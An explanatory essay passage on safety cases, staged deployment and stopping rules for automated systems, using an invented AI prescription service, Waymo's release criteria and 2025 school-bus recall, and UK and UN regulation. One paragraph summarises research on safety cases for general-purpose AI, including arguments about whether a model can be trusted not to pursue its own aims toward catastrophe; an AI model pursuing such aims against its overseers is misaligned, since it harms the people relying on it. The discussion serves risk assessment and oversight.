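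A better answer is to change the limits of use. The software could decide a request only if the patient's record contains a normal kidney test from the past year, and send all other requests to a pharmacist. That would give pharmacists more work, and the service would need to check that test results reach the right patient's record. But an auditor could use the records to check whether a request met this condition, whereas nobody can use them to answer the original question.

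*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a similar rule for the company's cars. If Waymo hasn't established that it is ready for a major change, it delays the change while it deals with the critical problems.

### What regulators ask of driverless cars

The UN's new rules for automated driving make the safety case a legal requirement. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the January 2026 draft requires manufacturers to submit "claims, arguments, and supporting evidence" that the system is free from unreasonable risk. They must also run a safety management system that auditors inspect, and show that their simulations are credible.

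*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The draft sets requirements for behaviour, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical performance limits. Authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if the evidence doesn't convince them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told a UN meeting in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

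This puts a heavy burden on the official who reads the case. A weak argument is harder to reject than a failed test, particularly if the manufacturer employs far more specialists than the regulator. The approach may also have little direct effect in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and federal standards must be specific and objective. According to Sidley, the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

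California's new rules require a safety case that covers hardware, software and operational readiness, plus at least 50,000 test miles at each stage of the permit process for lighter vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The mileage alone is weak evidence. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles. A car with the same rate would have about an 82% chance of driving 50,000 miles without such a crash, and a car with twice that rate would still have about a 67% chance. California therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case.

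### How Waymo decides

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready. Waymo's own method uses twelve criteria, which form the main branches of its safety case. Favarò, Schnelle and their co-authors, all from Waymo, describe them in the 2025 paper. Four examples show how much they vary:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
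|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Collision avoidance | Whether the car does better than a model of an attentive driver when another road user creates a conflict |
| High severity | How the car performs in situations that could cause serious injuries, and how often staff discover new ones |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known problems within a set time |

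The first criterion is global in Loba's sense, the next two are based on scenarios, and the last measures the company's conduct. Waymo argues that there is no need to choose between overall statistics and behaviour in single events. That seems right, for the same reason that the prescription service needs both an overall ceiling and a limit for the antibiotic combination.

Each criterion has an owner, who reports on the new release. A committee of senior leaders considers the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo sets its targets before each round of evaluation, but the same board approves both the targets and the release. Waymo doesn't use a formula to combine the twelve results, because it doesn't think a single total for all the risks is currently achievable. One failed criterion seldom determines the decision, though Favarò and colleagues report that a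 single event has blocked a whole deployment.

Outsiders can't judge how demanding Waymo's release criteria are, because the paper includes no numerical targets. The paper calls for industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after they agree on what to measure. Until then, readers can check that Waymo considers risk to pedestrians, for example, but not how much of that risk it accepts.

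The criteria also can't guarantee that a company has foreseen every situation that could cause a failure, even when they cover that kind of failure. One of the twelve, published in May 2025, sets target rates for improper stops and stranded cars. In December the San Francisco blackout still left Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions. A citywide power cut is rare, so this doesn't show that the target was wrong.

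### Hospitals and general-purpose AI

England's health service requires both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case. The manufacturer follows the standard DCB0129, and the deploying organisation follows DCB0160, which covers the system's use in its own setting. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who approves the work.

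The second document is the more unusual requirement and probably the more useful to a deployer, because it covers local conditions that a supplier can't know, such as how complete a hospital's kidney records are.

Researchers have also begun to write safety cases for general-purpose AI models, though much of the published work consists of templates and sketches. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes four possible arguments: that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that other measures would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, and that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The first argument has the same weakness as a claim that a system had no severe failures in a test, because the testers may have missed a dangerous ability. These cases also concern deliberate misuse and a model's own aims, for which nobody has a failure rate like the one for repeat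 prescriptions.

### Written to justify a decision already made

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in the years before the crash, but had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Most of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

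Favarò and colleagues (2023) discuss a more general criticism from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She argues that people who set out to prove a system is safe tend to collect favourable evidence, often after the design is finished. The prescription service would be especially prone to this if it wrote its case after signing a contract and giving its pharmacists notice, because finding that the software was too dangerous would then be very expensive.

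Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can counter this bias. At Waymo, the safety case team is separate from the people who developed and ran the evaluation methods. The evaluators check that the team has described their methods correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Waymo (2025) also reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several months auditing its safety case programme. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows good practice in making its case, but it didn't independently measure how safe the cars are.

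Independence on paper isn't enough. The Nimrod project had an outside adviser, QinetiQ, which approved BAE's work without checking it properly. A reviewer needs time and access to the original data, and must have no financial interest in a favourable answer. For the prescription software, the reviewer should be able to regrade a sample of the trial's decisions, not just read a summary.

The other main protection is to state doubts explicitly. The service could pay someone to look for defeaters and publish those it couldn't answer. The Nimrod safety case, which left most hazards open or unclassified, would have been hard to reconcile with this practice. Haddon-Cave didn't recommend abandoning safety cases, but he wanted them renamed "risk cases" and made shorter and easier to understand. A busy manager is more likely to notice the kidney problem in a five-row table than on page 340.

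### How confident should the reader be?

Even a strong argument can depend on several uncertain claims, and the prescription case depends on four. If the service is 95% confident in each claim and the claims are independent, it can be about 81% (0.95⁴) confident that all four are true. To reach 95% overall, it would need to be nearly 99% confident in each. Both calculations leave out any doubts that no one has thought of.

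Loba and colleagues mention a proposal to calculate confidence more carefully using subjective logic, which separates how much someone believes a claim from how uncertain they are about it. But the inputs are still judgements. The service can calculate a confidence bound on its failure rate from four failures in 210,000 requests, but "95% confident that the graders understood the definition" is a guess. Confidence figures based on such guesses are more useful for finding the weakest claim than for telling patients how safe the software is.

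There is also little evidence that writing safety cases makes systems safer. Industries that adopted them after a disaster often changed their equipment, inspections and laws as well, so the effect of the safety cases is hard to isolate. Waymo has a good crash record and a detailed safety case, but the same engineers might have achieved the same record without one. The argument for using safety cases is therefore mostly practical. Writing down the kidney assumption takes very little effort compared with a trial of 210,000 requests, and it reveals a danger that the trial couldn't detect.

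A named person should sign the case, as England's clinical safety officers do, because members of a committee can more easily assume that somebody else has checked. The signature does little good if that person has no real power to refuse, and it could turn a junior employee into the "moral crumple zone" described earlier. In the invented service, the chief pharmacist should sign before managers reassign the pharmacists whose work the software would replace.

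## Releasing in stages, monitoring and withdrawing

The chief pharmacist signs on the basis of a trial in which the software's decisions had no effect on patients. Once the decisions take effect, people may behave differently. Reviewers may relax after a month without an error, and patients who get refills within minutes may ask for more. The MHRA, which regulates medical devices in Britain, runs a programme called AI Airlock in which companies try out AI devices under supervision. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports that real-world performance proved difficult to replicate in controlled settings. The failure rate the service accepts before release is therefore provisional, and the service needs a plan for finding out whether that rate was wrong.

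### Starting small

The trial was a form of silent running, in which software decides real requests but nobody acts on its decisions. Silent running harms no one, but it can't show how staff and patients respond once the decisions take effect.

The service could next let the software's decisions take effect after a pharmacist has checked each one. If pharmacists catch 80% of severe failures, then of the first six the software makes, they will catch about five and one will reach a patient. The service learns nearly as much about the software as it would if all six had reached patients.

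After that, the service can reduce the checking to its permanent level and let the software handle a limited number of requests, then more. If failures are independent and average m per stage, the chance of exactly k failures is:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

This formula gives the following results for three invented stages, each with an alarm that would seldom sound for software at the 0.005% limit:

| Requests | Severe failures at 0.005% | Severe failures at 0.02% | Alarm | False alarm at 0.005% | Chance of catching 0.02% |
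|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 or more | 3% | 26% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 4 | 4 or more | 2% | 57% |
| 50,000 | 2.5 | 10 | 6 or more | 4% | 93% |

The first stage is too short to distinguish a severe failure rate of 0.005% from one of 0.02%, but it can catch gross faults before they cause many failures. Suppose the software misreads the pharmacy's record system and fails severely on 0.2% of requests. The alarm would almost certainly sound within the first 5,000 requests, and probably after about 1,000. At full volume, the same fault would cause more than one severe failure a day.

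Going slowly can also harm patients. If the new arrangement really has about 4 severe failures a year and the pharmacists have 10, every three months of delay leads to one or two additional severe failures. The service should set the length of each stage in advance and expand when a stage ends without an alarm.

### A stopping rule

A stopping rule specifies which results will lead the service to switch the software off, and who will do it. The service should write the rule before release, because afterwards a manager who has promised savings will find reasons to wait for more data.

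At full volume, the service handles 50,000 requests a quarter, so the last row of the table can serve as a permanent rule. An alarm at five failures would catch a failure rate of 0.02% about 97% of the time, but would sound falsely in 11% of quarters. An alarm at eight would almost never sound falsely, but would catch that rate only 78% of the time. Six seems a reasonable compromise. Even then, software exactly at the limit would have about a 16% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, while software at half the limit would have less than a 1% chance. An alarm should therefore lead to a pause and an investigation before anyone cancels the contract.

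This rule still protects patients poorly. If the true rate is 0.02%, about ten severe failures occur each quarter. If each causes the harm it was graded for, about ten people have strokes, major bleeds or similar injuries. Counting failures as they occur, instead of at the end of the quarter, would stop the software at the sixth failure, after about eight weeks on average.

The rule also assumes that someone finds every severe failure. If staff find only half, the chance of catching a rate of 0.02% falls from 93% to 38%. Staff who rely on voluntary incident reports would probably find far fewer than half. A random audit doesn't solve this, since a sample of 1,000 decisions would contain only 0.2 severe failures on average. The service could instead ask local hospitals to report when its patients come in with a bleed or a stroke, and then re-examine those patients' recent refills.

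ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, argues that regulators should monitor software's performance instead of waiting for "smoking gun" events, because software usually harms people indirectly, for example through misleading outputs or too much trust. The pharmacy has several earlier signals available:

- severe errors that reviewers catch before they reach a patient
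- the share of planted failures that reviewers miss
- moderate failures, which are common enough that a doubling should show within a month or two
- a sudden change in the share of requests that the software approves or flags

These signals, like near misses, can't replace a count of severe failures, but a bad result is a good reason to pause before anyone is hurt.

The service also needs a rule that acts faster when failures cluster. Software at the limit would have three or more severe failures in one week only about once in 19 years. If a faulty update caused 100 in a week, as in the earlier example, the third would happen after about five hours. Some failures, such as approving a drug despite a recorded severe allergy to it, should stop the software the first time they happen.

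A service can't switch off its software if nobody is left to do the work. The pharmacy service handles about 550 requests a day, so it has to keep enough pharmacists in practice to handle them without the software, or arrange for a neighbouring pharmacy to help. Either option reduces the savings from the software, and the original business case should include the cost.

### What should reopen the decision

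The evidence for release can go out of date without triggering an alarm, most obviously when the model is updated. *AssuranceOps*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, recommends asking which evidence is still valid after an update and which changes need re-verification. The prescription service could do this with the table in its safety case. A new screen layout might affect only the reviewers' catch rate, while a retrained model would affect almost every claim. A hospital can also trigger a reassessment by altering a supplier's model. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, describes this as a significant change under EU device law if the alteration goes beyond the limits of the supplier's change plan.

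New users can change the failure rate even if the software stays the same. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, says institutions must ask whether particular people are using a system safely in a particular place and for a particular purpose. If the service opens a branch staffed by newly qualified pharmacists, it should measure their catch rate with planted failures before assuming the old rate applies to them.

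The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of cases. The severe failure rate is much higher for requests from kidney patients, so if the software still decided those requests, the service could check their share of all requests every week and notice a rise long before the extra failures appeared.

The service should also reopen the decision when a better alternative becomes available. Software that stays within its ceiling may no longer be the safer choice once pharmacists have better tools. Counting the software's failures won't show this, so the service could compare the two every year.

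A new kind of failure calls for a fresh decision about the release, even if the total number of failures is low, because nobody considered that kind of failure when they approved it.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in 2025 they had a problem with school buses that had not shown up in their crash record. Texas drivers must stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

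The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, began investigating in October after a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). By 20 November, the Austin school district had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

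The district, Austin ISD, said in its letter that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of them, a student was still in the road when the car drove past. Axios dates the update to 17 November, so some of the five may have happened before every car had it. Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. NHTSA wrote to Waymo on 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) to ask whether the company had stopped driving at those hours or planned to, and whether it had a fix.

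On 10 December Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The recall was a software update, and the cars remained in service. It covered versions released from 20 August until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. But Education Week (2026) reported in January that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May. If any of those came before 20 August, the recalled versions can't have caused them all.

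Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the violations in Austin continued, reaching 24 by mid-January. Five of these occurred in the last eight weeks or so, compared with 19 in the first 13 weeks. The update didn't end the violations but may have reduced them, although the school holidays in those eight weeks could also explain some of the drop.

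One of the later violations had a different cause, a mistake by the human safeguard. On 12 January an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. A software update that improved the car's driving would not necessarily have prevented this.

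NHTSA demanded that Waymo answer questions by 20 January about the fixes and about driving near schools, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, was still looking for the cause in March 2026. NewsNation's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus incidents* reported no injuries, although children were visible in six of the videos that a local television station reviewed.

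None of these incidents would have appeared in a crash rate, because the cars hit nobody. Waymo believes its cars pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do, and it could be right, but the counts aren't enough to tell without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

Still, Waymo should probably have accepted the district's request. It had already announced one fix that didn't fully work, and the next mistake could have killed a child. Taking its cars off the road completely would have been harder to justify, since many passengers would have switched to human drivers, who crash more often. Even a pause during school hours would have moved some passengers to human drivers, some of whom also pass stopped school buses. But Waymo could have reduced that number by avoiding only the streets where buses stop, at the times they stop there.

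With a stopping rule, the decision would have come much earlier. Suppose Waymo had decided in advance that after a second illegal passing in one city, it would keep its cars away from school buses until a new version passed a test with real buses. At 1.5 violations a week, that rule would have taken effect in about the second week of term. Waymo did not run tests with Austin's buses until December.

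### Britain's yearly check on self-driving vehicles

Section 38 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the transport secretary to assess every year how self-driving vehicles perform, including how consistent their performance is with the statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport says it would be unrealistic to expect no collisions, so the transport secretary will have to judge how many failures are acceptable.

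A yearly review is useful for spotting slow changes, but it would come far too late for a problem like Austin's. At 1.5 violations a week, a fault could cause more than 50 in a school year before the review. An average for the whole fleet could also hide one company's poor performance. The Act's other powers, which let regulators monitor safety data, enforce the rules and set up independent investigations, will matter more in an emergency. The department suggests the regulator could also use the safety principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction.

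### Learner plates for medical AI

The MHRA set up an independent commission in September 2025 to review how Britain regulates AI in healthcare. Its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, appeared on 10 September 2026 and contains 44 recommendations. More than 12,000 people contributed evidence or opinions to the review.

The commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and tight limits, and it would get fuller authorisation only once it had proved safe in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as the device was in use. Patients could look up a device's safety information, including any adverse incidents.

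Under the staged scheme, suppliers could work with healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. This is a sensible way to protect the first patients, but a well-prepared hospital will probably catch more errors than an ordinary one, so a failure rate measured there may understate the rate elsewhere. The MHRA could deal with this by requiring a further stage in ordinary hospitals before full authorisation.

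Other recommendations would help deployers notice when a decision needs reopening. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists one for identifying devices in use and controlling their versions, which would let a hospital connect a run of failures to a particular update. The commission also wants regular performance reports, fines for manufacturers that break the law, and contracts that set out each side's risk controls. If the contract for the prescription software set these out, the supplier couldn't leave all the monitoring to the pharmacy.

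The main doubt is whether hospitals have the staff to do the monitoring, since an alarm is of little use if nobody is free to investigate it. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the charity that helped gather the commission's evidence, called the health service's capacity and skills "the real test".

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 but committed only to exploring staged authorisation, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, and a timetable for all the recommendations is due by spring 2027.

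Some widely used AI may remain outside these rules. HTN reports that the MHRA doesn't currently regulate some AI scribes as medical devices if their only purpose is to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Clinics that use those scribes will have to set stopping rules and count errors themselves.
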